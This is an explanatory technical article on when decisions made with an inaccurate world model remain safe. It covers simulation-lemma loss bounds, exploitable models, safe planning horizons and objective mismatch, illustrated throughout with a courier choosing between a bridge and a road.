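# When Decisions Made with a Wrong World Model Are Safe, and When They Are Not

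## World models, model error and what counts as a safe decision

A world model is an agent's representation of how states of the world follow from earlier states and actions. The agent, which may be a robot, a piece of software or a person, uses the model to predict where each option would lead, then picks one. Outside toy problems, the model is always partly wrong. Several fields study when an agent that plans with a wrong model still acts well and when it fails: reinforcement learning (agents that learn from rewards), control theory (steering physical systems), decision theory (rational choice) and agent foundations (a branch of AI safety research on what agents are and how they can reason about a world larger than themselves).

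A courier delivers a parcel every day and can go by a bridge or by a road. Taking the road is always worth 5. Crossing the bridge is worth 10 if it holds and −100 if it fails. The courier's model puts the probability of failure at 0.01, so the expected value of crossing appears to be 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 100 = 8.9, and the courier crosses. If the true probability is 0.04, the model is wrong by a factor of four, but crossing still has an expected value of 5.6, which is more than the road. If the true probability is 0.10, the expected value of crossing is −1, and the courier should have taken the road. For a failure probability p, the expected value of crossing is 10 − 110p, which equals the road's 5 at p = 1/22, or about 0.045. The model's error changes the choice only if the estimated and true probabilities fall on opposite sides of that threshold.

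### Decisions in symbols

Researchers usually state such problems as a Markov decision process, in which an agent acts repeatedly, and each action affects both the immediate reward and the situation, or state, the agent faces next. In the notation of *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026), the process has a set of states S, a set of actions A, a distribution p₀ over starting states, and two functions. The transition function P(s, a, s′) gives the probability of arriving in state s′ after action a in state s. The reward function r(s, a, s′) gives the reward for that step. "Markov" means that the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state and action.

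In the courier example, the state records whether the last trip ended in *delivered* or *failed*. The road leads to *delivered* with probability 1. The bridge leads to *failed* with probability p and to *delivered* with probability 1 − p. Either way, the courier is back at the depot the next morning.

A policy π is a rule that says which action, or which mix of actions, to take in each situation. Its value is the expected sum of the rewards it earns, with later rewards counting for less:

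V(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and 1/(1 − γ) is the effective horizon, roughly the number of future steps that matter. With γ = 0.9 the horizon is 10, and always taking the road has a value of 50. Always crossing has a value of 89 under the courier's model, but its true value is 56 if the failure probability is 0.04 and −10 if it is 0.10. With γ = 0.99 the horizon is 100 and all these values are multiplied by ten, as is the gap between the modeled and true values of crossing.

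A world model here is an estimate of P. Many results measure its error by total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It equals half the sum of the absolute differences over all outcomes. For the bridge, the model's probabilities are (0.99, 0.01). If the true probabilities are (0.96, 0.04), the distance is half of 0.03 + 0.03, or 0.03, and if they are (0.90, 0.10), it is 0.09. For a whole model, *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) takes the largest such distance over all states and actions. The measure ignores payoffs. If the model puts the second probability at 0.01 and it is really 0.04, the courier loses nothing. The distance is the same if the estimate is 0.03 and the true value is 0.06, but the courier then takes a bridge worth 3.4 when the road is worth 5.

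*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of the claim that an agent with a good record must have a good model. The theorem covers an agent that can pursue chains of up to n sub-goals, and whose probability of success on each chain is at least 1 − δ times the best achievable. By offering the agent either-or choices between goals and seeing which it picks, an observer can estimate any transition probability P with an error of at most √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))). The theorem assumes a finite, fully observed world whose transition probabilities stay fixed.

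The bound is weak for rare events, and the courier's problem depends on one. With a true failure probability of 0.04, chains of 101 sub-goals and an agent that succeeds at least half as often as the best possible one, the bound guarantees only that the error is at most 0.039, so the estimate could be almost zero. Richens and colleagues conclude more generally that for any imperfect agent there can be low-probability transitions that it never had to learn.

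### Errors that more data can and cannot cure

Models go wrong for different reasons, which need different remedies. The simplest reason is too little data. On a bridge that fails one time in ten, ten crossings in a row will be free of failures about 35% of the time, so that record tells a courier very little about the failure rate. After a thousand crossings, the observed rate will almost always lie between 0.07 and 0.13, well above the 0.045 at which the choice changes. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, define this part of the error as the distance between the model fitted to N data points and the best model of the same type. It shrinks as N grows, so more data cures it, provided the agent keeps collecting data. A courier who gives up on the bridge after one early accident will never find out that the accident was bad luck. They treat separately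 the variation that comes from the training procedure, such as random starting weights, which can be reduced by better optimisation or by averaging over several trained models.

A model can also be misspecified, meaning that it comes from a class of hypotheses that does not contain the truth. The assumption that the class does contain the true world is called realizability, and it is especially hard to defend for an agent that is part of the world it models. Suppose the courier's model allows only a single failure probability, the same every day, but the bridge never fails on calm days and fails with probability 0.10 on windy ones. If one day in ten is windy, the overall failure rate is 0.01. The courier's estimate is then correct on average, and further crossings would confirm it. The courier keeps crossing in high wind, where crossing is worth −1, and earns an average of 8.9 a day, while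 a policy that checked the weather would earn 9.5. In the scheme of Haußmann and colleagues, this error persists even with infinite data and perfect training. Correcting it requires enlarging the class or revising the assumptions, here by adding wind to the model.

An agent may get no warning that its model class is wrong. Common methods divide a model's uncertainty into irreducible noise in the world and the model's ignorance. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, argue that these methods count systematic error as noise. They trained a deep ensemble, a group of separately trained neural networks whose disagreement serves as the measure of ignorance, on a synthetic curve with one stretch that was hard to fit but almost free of noise. The networks fitted that stretch poorly, yet the ensemble's estimates there were high for noise and low for ignorance. A courier who blamed the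 windy-day failures on bad luck would make the same mistake. Regularisation, the pressure towards simple solutions that training needs when data are finite, caused the error even though the networks were in principle flexible enough to represent the curve. Scarce data and a wrong model class are therefore harder to separate in practice than in theory, as Haußmann and colleagues also concede about their own scheme.

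A model can also become wrong because the world changes. Suppose the bridge failed with probability 0.01 for a thousand crossings, then a flood weakened it, and it now fails with probability 0.10. After another 100 trips, a courier who pools all the records will have seen about 20 failures in 1,100 crossings, an estimate of 0.018, and will keep crossing. The pooled estimate reaches the break-even point only after about 650 trips on the weakened bridge, each with an expected loss of 6 relative to the road. The records from before the flood keep the estimate too low, and only data from after the flood help correct it.

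Yang (2026), in *Changepoint-Aware World Models*, produced this effect in a simulated walking robot. The agent was DreamerV3, which learns a world model and trains its policy inside it. After training, Yang doubled gravity. When the agent kept learning from its store of about 150,000 past steps, most of them recorded under the old gravity, its average return between 30,000 and 90,000 frames after the change was 256. Cutting the store to the latest 10,000 steps raised the average to 459. When Yang instead multiplied gravity by 1.5, keeping the old data worked better. The agent that kept them recovered to about 900, near its level before the change, while the one that discarded them levelled off around 716. The experiment covered one walking task with three random seeds, so the exact figures deserve little weight. The reversal is plausible, though, because after a small change most of the old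 data are still roughly accurate.

A harder case is a world that changes because of what the agent does. Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, make the transition probabilities and rewards depend on the policy in use. Their examples are recommender systems that change how people use a platform and self-driving cars that change how pedestrians and other drivers behave.

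Suppose the bridge wears under the courier's cart and recovers on idle days, so that it fails with probability 0.01 + 0.09θ, where θ is the share of days on which the courier crosses. After an idle season, the failure probability is 0.01 and the bridge looks excellent, so the courier crosses every day. This raises the probability to 0.10, and after that season the bridge looks terrible, so the courier stops. Each season's decision is wrong even though the data are accurate, because the decision changes the failure probability.

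Mandal and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges if the world responds smoothly and mildly enough, relative to a penalty term that keeps the policy from changing abruptly. It converges to a *stable* policy, one that is best for the world it has itself brought about, up to an approximation that the penalty introduces. A stable policy may not be the best overall. A courier who crosses on 39% of days brings the failure rate to 0.045, where bridge and road are worth the same, so the courier has no reason to change. The average income is then 5, the same as for never crossing, while crossing on 20% of days would earn 5.38. According to *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025), all earlier work on the problem aimed at suboptimal stable policies of this kind. More data gathered under one policy cannot lead the courier to the better one.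 The courier needs data from several values of θ, or a model of how the bridge responds to traffic.

### Three meanings of "safe"

The literature uses "safe" for at least three different properties of a decision made with a wrong model, often without saying which.

In one sense, a decision is safe if it loses little value. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, consider a manager who will not deploy a new strategy without some assurance that it does at least as well as the current one. They call a policy safe if its true value is guaranteed to be no lower than that of a given baseline. The policy that looks best in the model has no such guarantee. If the baseline is to take the road, crossing the bridge meets the standard when the true failure probability is 0.04 but not when it is 0.10. Other authors use a stricter standard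 and compare with the best achievable policy. A courier who sticks to the road when the bridge fails only once in a hundred trips matches the baseline but still gives up 3.9 a day.

Safety can also mean that a limit on harm holds, whatever the reward for breaking it. The usual formalism is the constrained Markov decision process, which adds a cost function and a threshold to the ingredients above. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, found seven common forms of the constraint, from a limit on expected total cost to a requirement that the cost stay under its threshold at every step with probability 1. The same decision can satisfy one form and violate another. Suppose each bridge failure counts as one unit of cost and the courier crosses for 30 days. At a true failure probability of 0.04, the expected number of failures is 1.2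 and the chance of at least one is 71%. Under the courier's model, the figures are 0.3 and 26%. A limit of 0.75 is therefore met if it applies to the true chance of any failure, but exceeded if it applies to the true expected number. The chance can never exceed the expected number, so limiting the expected number is a cautious substitute for limiting the chance, but the two constraints are not equivalent, as *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also stresses. The strictest form allows no failure at all, so the courier could not cross even with a perfect model.

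In the most recent usage, from *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, a model is safe if it never rates the worse of two policies above the better one. If it does, an optimiser can exploit the error by choosing the worse policy. A safe model in this sense can still misjudge how well each policy performs. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), from Google DeepMind, used a video-generating world model to predict how often eight robot policies would succeed at everyday handling tasks. The predicted success rates were too low, but the model ranked the policies accurately. In *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026), some models reversed a ranking. When the experimenters cut video generation to two sampling steps, models trained only to reconstruct images placed the robot policy Octo above OpenVLA, although OpenVLA did better on real robots.

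The courier can pass one of these tests and fail another. In the table below, the harm limit is a failure risk of at most 0.02 on any day, and the value lost is measured against the better of the two routes.

| Estimated failure probability | True failure probability | Choice | Value lost per day | Harm limit holds? | Ranking correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.04 | bridge | 0 | no | yes |
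| 0.01 | 0.046 | bridge | 0.06 | no | no |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | bridge | 6 | no | no |
| 0.10 | 0.01 | road | 3.9 | yes | no |

When the true probability is 0.04, the courier makes the best choice but breaks the limit every day, even though the estimate of 0.01 gave every reason to think the limit held. At 0.046, the model ranks the routes in the wrong order, but the courier earns almost as much as on the better route. In the last row, the courier is too pessimistic, harms nobody and gives up nearly half of the 8.9 it could have earned.

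A model that ranks all policies correctly also identifies the best one, so an agent that follows it loses no value. The converse fails, because a model can identify the best policy and still misrank the rest. Neither property is enough to check a limit on harm, because the agent needs the probability of the harmful event, and a model can get that wrong even if it ranks every policy correctly. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) accordingly argues that a world model used in place of tests on real robots should preserve the policies' "ranking, success prediction, and risk profile".

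## Bounding the loss from a given amount of model error

Suppose an agent knows only that, in every state and for every action, its world model's predicted distribution over next states is within total variation distance δ of the true one. This is enough to bound the error in the model's estimate of a policy's value and the loss from planning with the model. Both bounds depend heavily on how far ahead the agent looks. If δ is 0.01, the estimated value can be off by about 8% of the maximum over an effective horizon of 10 steps, and by half of the maximum over 100 steps.

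### The simulation lemma

*Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (Kearns and Singh, 2002) proved the first result of this kind, the simulation lemma, for use in an exploration algorithm. The agent counts how often it has tried each action in each state. After enough tries it treats the state as known, and it plans inside a partial model that covers the known states. Its plans are worth following only if values in the partial model are close to the true ones. The lemma shows that, with N states, a horizon of T steps and a largest possible return of G, every policy's value in the model is within ε of its true value if every transition probability and reward in the model is accurate to the order of (ε/NTG)².

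Later authors measured the error of a whole distribution instead of each probability separately, which gives a simpler bound with a short proof. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the agent knows them exactly. Let V(s) be the true value of following some policy from state s, and V̂(s) its value in the model. In either world, the value of a state is the immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state:

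V(s) = r(s) + γ Σ P(s, s′) V(s′)

V̂(s) = r(s) + γ Σ P̂(s, s′) V̂(s′)

Here P and P̂ are the true and modeled transition probabilities under the policy, and the sums run over next states s′. Subtracting one line from the other, and adding and removing γ Σ P̂(s, s′) V(s′), gives

V(s) − V̂(s) = γ Σ [P(s, s′) − P̂(s, s′)] V(s′) + γ Σ P̂(s, s′) [V(s′) − V̂(s′)]

The sum containing P − P̂ is the effect of mispredicting one transition. The model puts at most δ of the probability in the wrong place, and no two states differ in value by more than 1/(1 − γ), so this sum is at most δ/(1 − γ). The remaining sum is an average of the same value gap one step later, so it cannot exceed D, the largest gap over all states. Therefore D ≤ γδ/(1 − γ) + γD, and solving for D gives

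D ≤ γδ/(1 − γ)²

The bound has two factors of the effective horizon because the model can mispredict at every step, and each misprediction can change every later reward. Errors in the reward function do less damage, as *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out. If the modeled rewards are off by at most ε_R, the bound grows by ε_R/(1 − γ), which has only one factor of the horizon because a wrong reward does not move the agent to a different state.

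With δ = 0.01 and exact rewards, the bound on the loss is 0.9 at γ = 0.9, where the largest possible value is 10. At γ = 0.99 the bound is 99 and the largest possible value is 100, so it guarantees almost nothing. At γ = 0.999 the bound is 9,990, which exceeds the largest possible value of 1,000, so it guarantees nothing.

### The tight bound

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, traced these impossible figures to the recursion in the proof. The recursion adds another δ of misplaced probability at every step, as if none had been misplaced before. With δ = 0.01, the total reaches 2 after 200 steps, although the misplaced probability can't exceed 1.

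They fix this by tracking how much the two worlds' state distributions overlap after t steps. The overlap is the sum, over all states, of the smaller of the two probabilities of being in that state. It equals 1 minus the total variation distance between the distributions. The agent starts in the same state in both worlds, so the overlap begins at 1. From any state, the true and modeled distributions over next states overlap by at least 1 − δ, so each step preserves at least a fraction 1 − δ of the current overlap. After t steps, at least (1 − δ)ᵗ remains. With δ = 0.01, this bound is about 37% after 100 steps and 13% after 200.

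Expected rewards at step t can differ only through the probability that no longer overlaps, and each unit of it accounts for a difference of at most 1. The gap at step t is thus at most 1 − (1 − δ)ᵗ. Adding these gaps with their discounts gives Lobel and Parr's bound for exact rewards:

D ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − δ))

| γ | Largest possible value | Older bound, δ = 0.01 | Tight bound, δ = 0.01 |
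|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99 | 49.75 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 9,990 | 909 |

Let x = γδ/(1 − γ), which is roughly the error per step times the effective horizon. The older bound is a share x of the largest possible value, and the tight bound is a share x/(1 + x). They are nearly equal when x is small and diverge as x approaches 1. Some papers tighten the older bound by capping the misplaced probability at 1, as *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) does for the state an agent reaches after a fixed number of steps. Applying that cap at every step with γ = 0.99 would give a bound of 62.8, which is most of the way from the older bound to the tight one. Many papers still use the older bound. *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026), for instance, states it as the standard lemma.

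Lobel and Parr also showed that nobody can improve on their bound without further assumptions, because a world with two states attains it. An example is a bridge that earns 1 a day while it stands and that nobody will rebuild if it collapses. In one world it never collapses, and its value at γ = 0.99 is 100. In the other it collapses with probability 0.01 each day, which has the same effect as lowering γ to 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801, and its value is 1/(1 − 0.9801), or 50.25. The difference of 49.75 equals the bound. It is the same whichever world is the real one, so a model that leaves out a 1% daily risk of permanent loss can overstate the value of a policy by a factor of about two.

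### From a wrong value to a wrong choice

The lemma compares one policy in two worlds. A planner's loss is the difference between two policies in the true world: π*, which is best in fact, and π̂, which is best in the model. It splits into three parts:

V(π*) − V(π̂) = [V(π*) − V̂(π*)] + [V̂(π*) − V̂(π̂)] + [V̂(π̂) − V(π̂)]

Suppose the courier's model puts the bridge's failure probability at 0.01 when it is really 0.10. The road is the better route, and the model values it correctly, so its error there contributes 0 to the loss. The model rates the road 3.9 below the bridge, which contributes −3.9, and it overrates the bridge by 9.9, which contributes 9.9. The daily loss is 0 − 3.9 + 9.9 = 6. The first 6 of the 9.9 cancels the road's real advantage, which the courier gives up by crossing the bridge. The remaining 3.9 makes the bridge look better than the road but does not add to the loss.

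The middle part is never positive, since π̂ is the best policy in the model. The loss is therefore at most the sum of the two value errors, which is at most twice the bound above. This limits the loss to 1.65 at γ = 0.9 and 99.5 at γ = 0.99. *Dual-Frontier* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a minimal case in which the loss is twice the value error. Two options are really worth 2β and 0, but the model rates both at β. Each rating is off by β, and an agent that breaks the tie the wrong way loses 2β.

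Transition errors alone can produce the same result on a long horizon. Suppose a courier with discount factor γ = 0.99 is choosing between two employers. The first pays 0.99 a day, with a 0.01 chance each day of a permanent raise to 1. The courier's model replaces the raise with permanent dismissal without pay. The second employer pays nothing and never will, but the model includes a 0.01 chance each day of a permanent wage of 1. Under the model, both jobs are worth 49.75, but their true values are 99.5 and 0. The courier could therefore choose the second job and lose everything there was to gain, even though the model's transition probabilities are never off by more than one percentage point.

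### Exploitable models

These bounds limit the size of a mistake. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* asks instead when a model can avoid putting two policies in the wrong order. Its definition concerns a pair of transition models, a task and a set of policies Π. The models P and P̂ are *exploitable* if Π contains two policies π and π′ such that

V(π) > V(π′) in P, while V̂(π′) > V̂(π) in P̂.

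A model is *trivial* on Π if all policies in Π have the same value under it. Two models are *equivalent* on Π if they rank all its policies alike. The main theorem states that if Π contains an open subset, every non-trivial, non-equivalent pair of models is exploitable. A set contains an open subset if it includes some policy together with every small change to that policy's action probabilities. For such sets, the theorem rules out non-trivial pairs in which one model errs only mildly, for example by rating some policies equal when one is slightly better.

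The proof compares how value changes with the policy in the two worlds. With finitely many states and actions, the value is a ratio of two polynomials in the action probabilities, so it has a gradient, which points in the direction where the value rises fastest. If the two worlds' gradients point in different directions at some policy in the open subset, then some small change to that policy raises the value in one world and lowers it in the other. A step in that direction and a step in the opposite direction give two policies, and the one with the higher value in one world has the lower value in the other. If instead the gradients agree throughout the subset, they agree for all policies, because the values are ratios of polynomials. The two values then rise and fall together everywhere, so the models are equivalent, which contradicts the assumption.

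The theorem applies even to the courier's harmless error, an estimate of 0.01 when the truth is 0.04. The error reverses the ranking of two rules that are both worse than crossing every day. Under the cautious rule, the courier takes the road on the day after a failure and the bridge on all other days. Under the random rule, the courier takes the bridge each morning with probability 0.98. At γ = 0.9, starting after a successful delivery, the cautious rule is worth 88.65 in the model and the random rule 88.22. Their true values are 55.79 and 55.88. Failures are more common than in the model, so the cautious rule sends the courier to the road more often than expected. Choosing the cautious rule over the random one therefore loses 0.09 in true value.

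The theorem still holds if we consider only the set of all policies within any fixed distance of the best value, or only the set of nearly deterministic policies. However, the proof requires finite sets of states and actions, and it shows only that a misranked pair exists, not that a planner would ever choose between the two policies. Practitioners usually use "exploitation" to mean something more active. *RENEW* (2026), for example, uses the term for cases where an optimiser finds the transitions a model gets wrong and earns high returns there that do not carry over to the real environment. Whether a planner seeks out a model's errors in this way depends on how it searches and what data the model is based on.

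The theorem may not apply to a smaller set of policies. For example, the courier whose estimate is 0.01 when the truth is 0.04 has an unexploitable model if the only policies are "always bridge" and "always road." A more general result holds for the related problem of reward hacking, in which the agent has the right transitions but the wrong reward function. On a finite set of policies, under mild conditions, any reward function has a non-trivial and non-equivalent substitute that never reverses the ranking of two policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows by counterexample that the same guarantee does not hold for transition models.

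The counterexample has two states and two actions. The agent earns 1 for taking the first action in the first state or the second action in the second state, and nothing otherwise. It can choose from three policies. The first picks the rewarded action in both states and earns 1 at every step. The second picks the wrong action in both and earns nothing. The third always takes the first action, so it earns 1 only while in the first state. Because the agent is equally likely to start in either state, the third policy ranks strictly between the other two whatever the transition probabilities are. The ranking is therefore the same under every transition model, so there is no pair of models that rank the policies differently without reversing any two of them. An agent could use any model here and still rank the policies correctly. However, the example shows that a small set of policies does not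 guarantee that such a pair exists, and the paper leaves open which conditions on a task would.

### A safe horizon

Since strict reversals are almost unavoidable and many of them are as cheap as the courier's 0.09, the same paper introduces a tolerance. Two models are *ε-exploitable* if some pair of policies differs by more than ε in each world, in opposite directions. Adding the two inequalities shows that the value errors of the two policies must then total more than 2ε, so at least one of them exceeds ε. If Lobel and Parr's bound is no larger than ε, such a reversal is impossible. Solving for the effective horizon at which the bound equals ε gives the safe horizon, for rewards between 0 and 1:

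H(ε, δ) = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

With an error of 0.01 and a tolerance of 1, the square root is √400 = 20, so H = (2 + 20)/2 = 11. If an agent's effective horizon is at most 11 steps, where the largest possible value is 11, its model will never reverse the order of two policies by more than 1 each way. The paper also offers a rule of thumb, √(ε/δ), which is always cautious and gives 10 here.

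Extending the safe horizon to 101 steps at the same tolerance requires reducing the model error a hundredfold, to 0.0001. The error can be larger if the tolerance may grow with the horizon. If the tolerance is always one eleventh of the largest possible value, for example, an error of 0.001 is small enough for 101 steps.

The formula is exact for the worst case. Suppose one state gives a reward of 1 per step, and the other gives no reward and has no exit. In the true world, one action is safe, while the other leads to the state with no reward with probability δ. The model swaps the two actions. Beyond H steps, the resulting reversal exceeds ε.

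The safe horizon limits reversals, but a planner can lose more than ε without a reversal. In the example of the two employers, the jobs have equal value in the model, so there is no reversal, yet the wrong choice loses 99.5. Within the safe horizon each value error is at most ε, which still allows a loss of 2ε. The tolerance also scales with the range of the rewards, so a rare but very large loss makes any guarantee of this type weak. The courier's payoffs range from −100 to 10, so a tolerance of 1 in the formula means 110 in the courier's units, twice what the road earns in 11 days. A tolerance of 5.5, about one day's income from the road, corresponds to ε = 0.05 and allows a horizon of only 2.8 days.

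### Planning less far ahead than the task requires

The safe horizon assumes that the task and the planner share one discount factor. But often the task has a long horizon and the agent can choose only how far ahead to plan. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, studied this choice for models estimated from data. They let the agent plan with a discount factor γ lower than the task's, and evaluated the resulting policy using the task's discount factor.

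Their explanation is overfitting. For a given reward function, they counted the policies that would be optimal under at least one possible set of transition probabilities. At γ = 0 there is only one, barring ties, because the agent takes the largest immediate reward. The set grows with γ until it contains a large part of all deterministic policies. With ten states and two actions, that is at least 256 out of 1,024. A planner that looks far ahead therefore chooses from more policies, and with little data it is more likely to choose one that looks good only by chance.

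Jiang and colleagues proved a bound on the loss from planning with a discount factor γ below the task's own, γ_task. The loss from ignoring part of the future is at most (γ_task − γ)/((1 − γ_task)(1 − γ)) for rewards up to 1, and this limit shrinks as γ approaches γ_task. The loss from estimation error has a bound that grows with 1/(1 − γ)² and with the number of candidate policies, and falls with the square root of the number of samples. An intermediate γ minimises the sum of the two bounds, and this γ is higher when there is more data.

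The bound is far too loose to use for choosing the planning discount factor. For a task with discount factor 0.99 and a planner using 0.9, it allows a loss of 90 out of a possible 100 just from discounting the future more heavily. With ten states, two actions and 50 samples of each action in each state, it allows another 74 from estimation error at 95% confidence. The evidence for the trade-off comes from the paper's experiments on 1,000 random decision processes of that size, with a task discount factor of 0.99 and each process estimated from 5 to 50 random ten-step trajectories. The planning discount factor with the smallest loss rose with the amount of data, but on average it stayed below 0.65, which is an effective horizon of less than three steps in a task with a horizon of 100.

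The same pattern appeared in a larger problem, where the planner had an accurate simulator but could run only a limited number of simulated trajectories. An intermediate planning depth did best, and the best depth increased as the number of trajectories went from 5,000 to 100,000. To choose γ in practice, Jiang and colleagues tried cross-validation, which scores each candidate on data held back from training. The resulting loss was close to that of the best fixed γ at every sample size.

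Short-sighted planning does well in random decision processes because a few steps usually suffice to move from any state to any other. Suppose instead that the courier can pay 5 today for a repair that brings in an extra 1 on every later day. At γ = 0.99 the repair is worth 99 − 5 = 94. A courier who plans with γ = 0.8 values the later income at only 4 and declines, however good the model is. *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) found that the benefit of a lower discount factor depends on how evenly the data cover the states and on how quickly the influence of the starting state fades, and it notes that a low discount factor has done harm in other settings. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* presents the safe horizon as support for Jiang and colleagues. In both results, a worse model calls for a shorter horizon, but the safe horizon does not account for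 the later rewards that a short-sighted planner ignores.

### What the bounds leave out

All of these results take as given δ, the largest error over all states and actions. An agent that can try every action in every state can estimate δ by sampling, and Zhu and colleagues give a formula for how many samples are enough. With two states and two actions, the courier would need about 36,000 trips for each combination of state and action to guarantee an error of at most 0.01 with 95% confidence. Those trips include 36,000 crossings on the day after a failure, and at one trip a day, a single combination would take 98 years.

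A less demanding version of the lemma weights each error by how often the agent encounters it. Ahmed and Khalil (2026), in *Memphis*, applied this version to a simulated task in which an AI system directs two workers in Cairo who buy parts and build desk lamps. A language model simulates the workers, the shops and the city. To bound the difference between the expected number of lamps in the simulation and in reality, they take the average error at each step over the situations the agent actually reaches, add these averages, and multiply the sum by the largest possible number of lamps. Errors about shops that the agent never visits don't affect the bound. Ahmed and Khalil did not estimate the error at each step, so their bound has no numerical value. Measuring the error on existing data is easier, but *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* shows that the bound then needs an extra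 term for how much the new policy differs from the one that collected the data.

Total variation distance is a poor measure of model error for many physical systems. If a robot arm moves deterministically and the model predicts a position a millimetre from the true one, the two predictions share no probability, and the distance is 1. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) instead measures the error as a physical distance and assumes that nearby states and actions lead to nearby next states. Let L_f be the largest factor by which one step of the world can magnify a small difference in state or action, and L_π the corresponding factor for the policy. The bound holds only if γL_f(1 + L_π) is less than 1, so discounting must reduce the weight of future steps faster than small deviations grow. Even when both factors equal 1, γ must be below 0.5, so the bound covers only very stable systems or very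 short horizons.

The bounds also assume the worst placement of the error. Zhang (2025), in *Lecture 2b*, derives an exact expression for the value gap over a finite number of steps, when only the transition probabilities differ:

V(π) − V̂(π) = Σₜ E[ Σ (P(sₜ, aₜ, s′) − P̂(sₜ, aₜ, s′)) V̂ₜ₊₁(s′) ]

The expectation is over the states and actions that the policy encounters in the true world, and V̂ₜ₊₁ is the modeled value of what follows. An error contributes only if the agent reaches the state where it occurs and the outcomes that the model confuses differ in modeled value. Lobel and Parr's bound must cover an agent that encounters the largest error at every step and whose entire possible future reward depends on the outcome, as in the example of the bridge that nobody rebuilds.

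Model error matters much less for the courier's usual bridge. Whatever happens on a trip, the courier is back at the depot the next morning with the same prospects, so a mistaken failure probability affects only that day's payoff. An error of 0.01 in that probability changes the bridge's estimated payoff by 110 × 0.01 = 1.1 a day. With rewards scaled to run from 0 to 1, the total error is 1 at γ = 0.99, whereas the tight bound allows about 50.

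Lobel and Parr's result rules out a sharper bound stated only in terms of δ and γ. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) infers from it that no sharper analysis of the gap is possible, so further progress must come from the way models are trained. But Zhu and colleagues' bound uses more information than δ and γ. It multiplies the error in each state the agent visits by the spread of modeled future values, and adds the error in expected reward. For the courier the spread is zero, and the bound gives exactly 1.1 a day.

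## Checking whether the errors affect the decision

A bound on the total loss has to allow for errors where they would do the most harm. An agent facing a particular choice can ask the narrower question of whether its errors are large enough to change what it picks.

### The break-even margin

The courier should cross the bridge whenever the failure probability is below the break-even point of 5/110, or about 0.045. If the true probability is 0.01, the bridge is better than the road by 3.9, and the courier can overestimate the risk by up to 0.035 and still choose correctly. Underestimating the risk doesn't change the choice, because it makes the bridge look even better.

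For a general version, let Q(a) be the true value of action a, and let e(a) be the amount by which the model overrates it. The model ranks the best action a* above another action b exactly when

e(b) − e(a*) < Q(a*) − Q(b)

The right-hand side is the margin. The left-hand side is the amount by which the errors favour b, so an error that raises or lowers all values equally has no effect. A courier who misreads what the customer pays, and so overrates both routes by 50, still picks the right one. If the agent knows only that no value is off by more than ε, the left-hand side could be as large as 2ε, so the choice is certain to be right only if the margin is larger than 2ε.

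When two actions are nearly tied, a tiny error can reverse them. Suppose the true failure probability is 0.046 and the courier's estimate is 0.045. The courier crosses but should have taken the road. Counting failures is not a practical way to avoid this mistake, because it takes about 44,000 crossings to bring the standard error down to 0.001. But the mistake loses only 0.06 a day. A wrong choice never loses more value than the difference in errors that caused it, so little value is lost when a tiny error reverses a near tie. The wrong choice can still break a limit on harm, though.

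A model can also be wrong about almost everything and still lead to the right decision every time. Suppose the courier's model also predicts the colour of the bridge, the depth of the river and the timetable of the boats, and gets all of them wrong. If its estimate of the failure probability is on the correct side of 0.045, the courier still chooses the right route every day. Yet the model would score very poorly if its errors were averaged over everything it predicts.

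### Objective mismatch

Most methods for learning a world model ignore margins. They train a neural network to predict the next state as accurately as possible, then give it to a planner that looks for high reward. Training therefore improves prediction accuracy in the hope that reward will improve too. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named this problem in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*.

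"Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning" compares the accuracy of world models with the reward a planner earns by using them. It covers 1,000 models of cartpole, a task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, and 2,400 models of half-cheetah, a simulated running robot. Each model was scored by its likelihood, which is how probable it made the transitions in a test set. Planners tended to earn more with higher-likelihood models when the test set came from expert runs, but there was no clear trend when it covered the whole state space. A good planner visits only a small part of that space, so accuracy elsewhere does not help it.

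Lambert and colleagues also altered a cartpole model on purpose. Planning with the original model earned a reward of 176. They then used a search algorithm to change only the network's last layer, about 1% of its parameters, in order to lower the reward, with a heavy penalty for any drop in likelihood. The reward fell to 98, while the likelihood improved slightly. The controls planned with the two models looked much alike except for a peak around step 25. This shows that a model with a good likelihood can still lead to poor control. It does not show how often normal training produces such a model. The scatter among the 3,400 unaltered models is better evidence of that.

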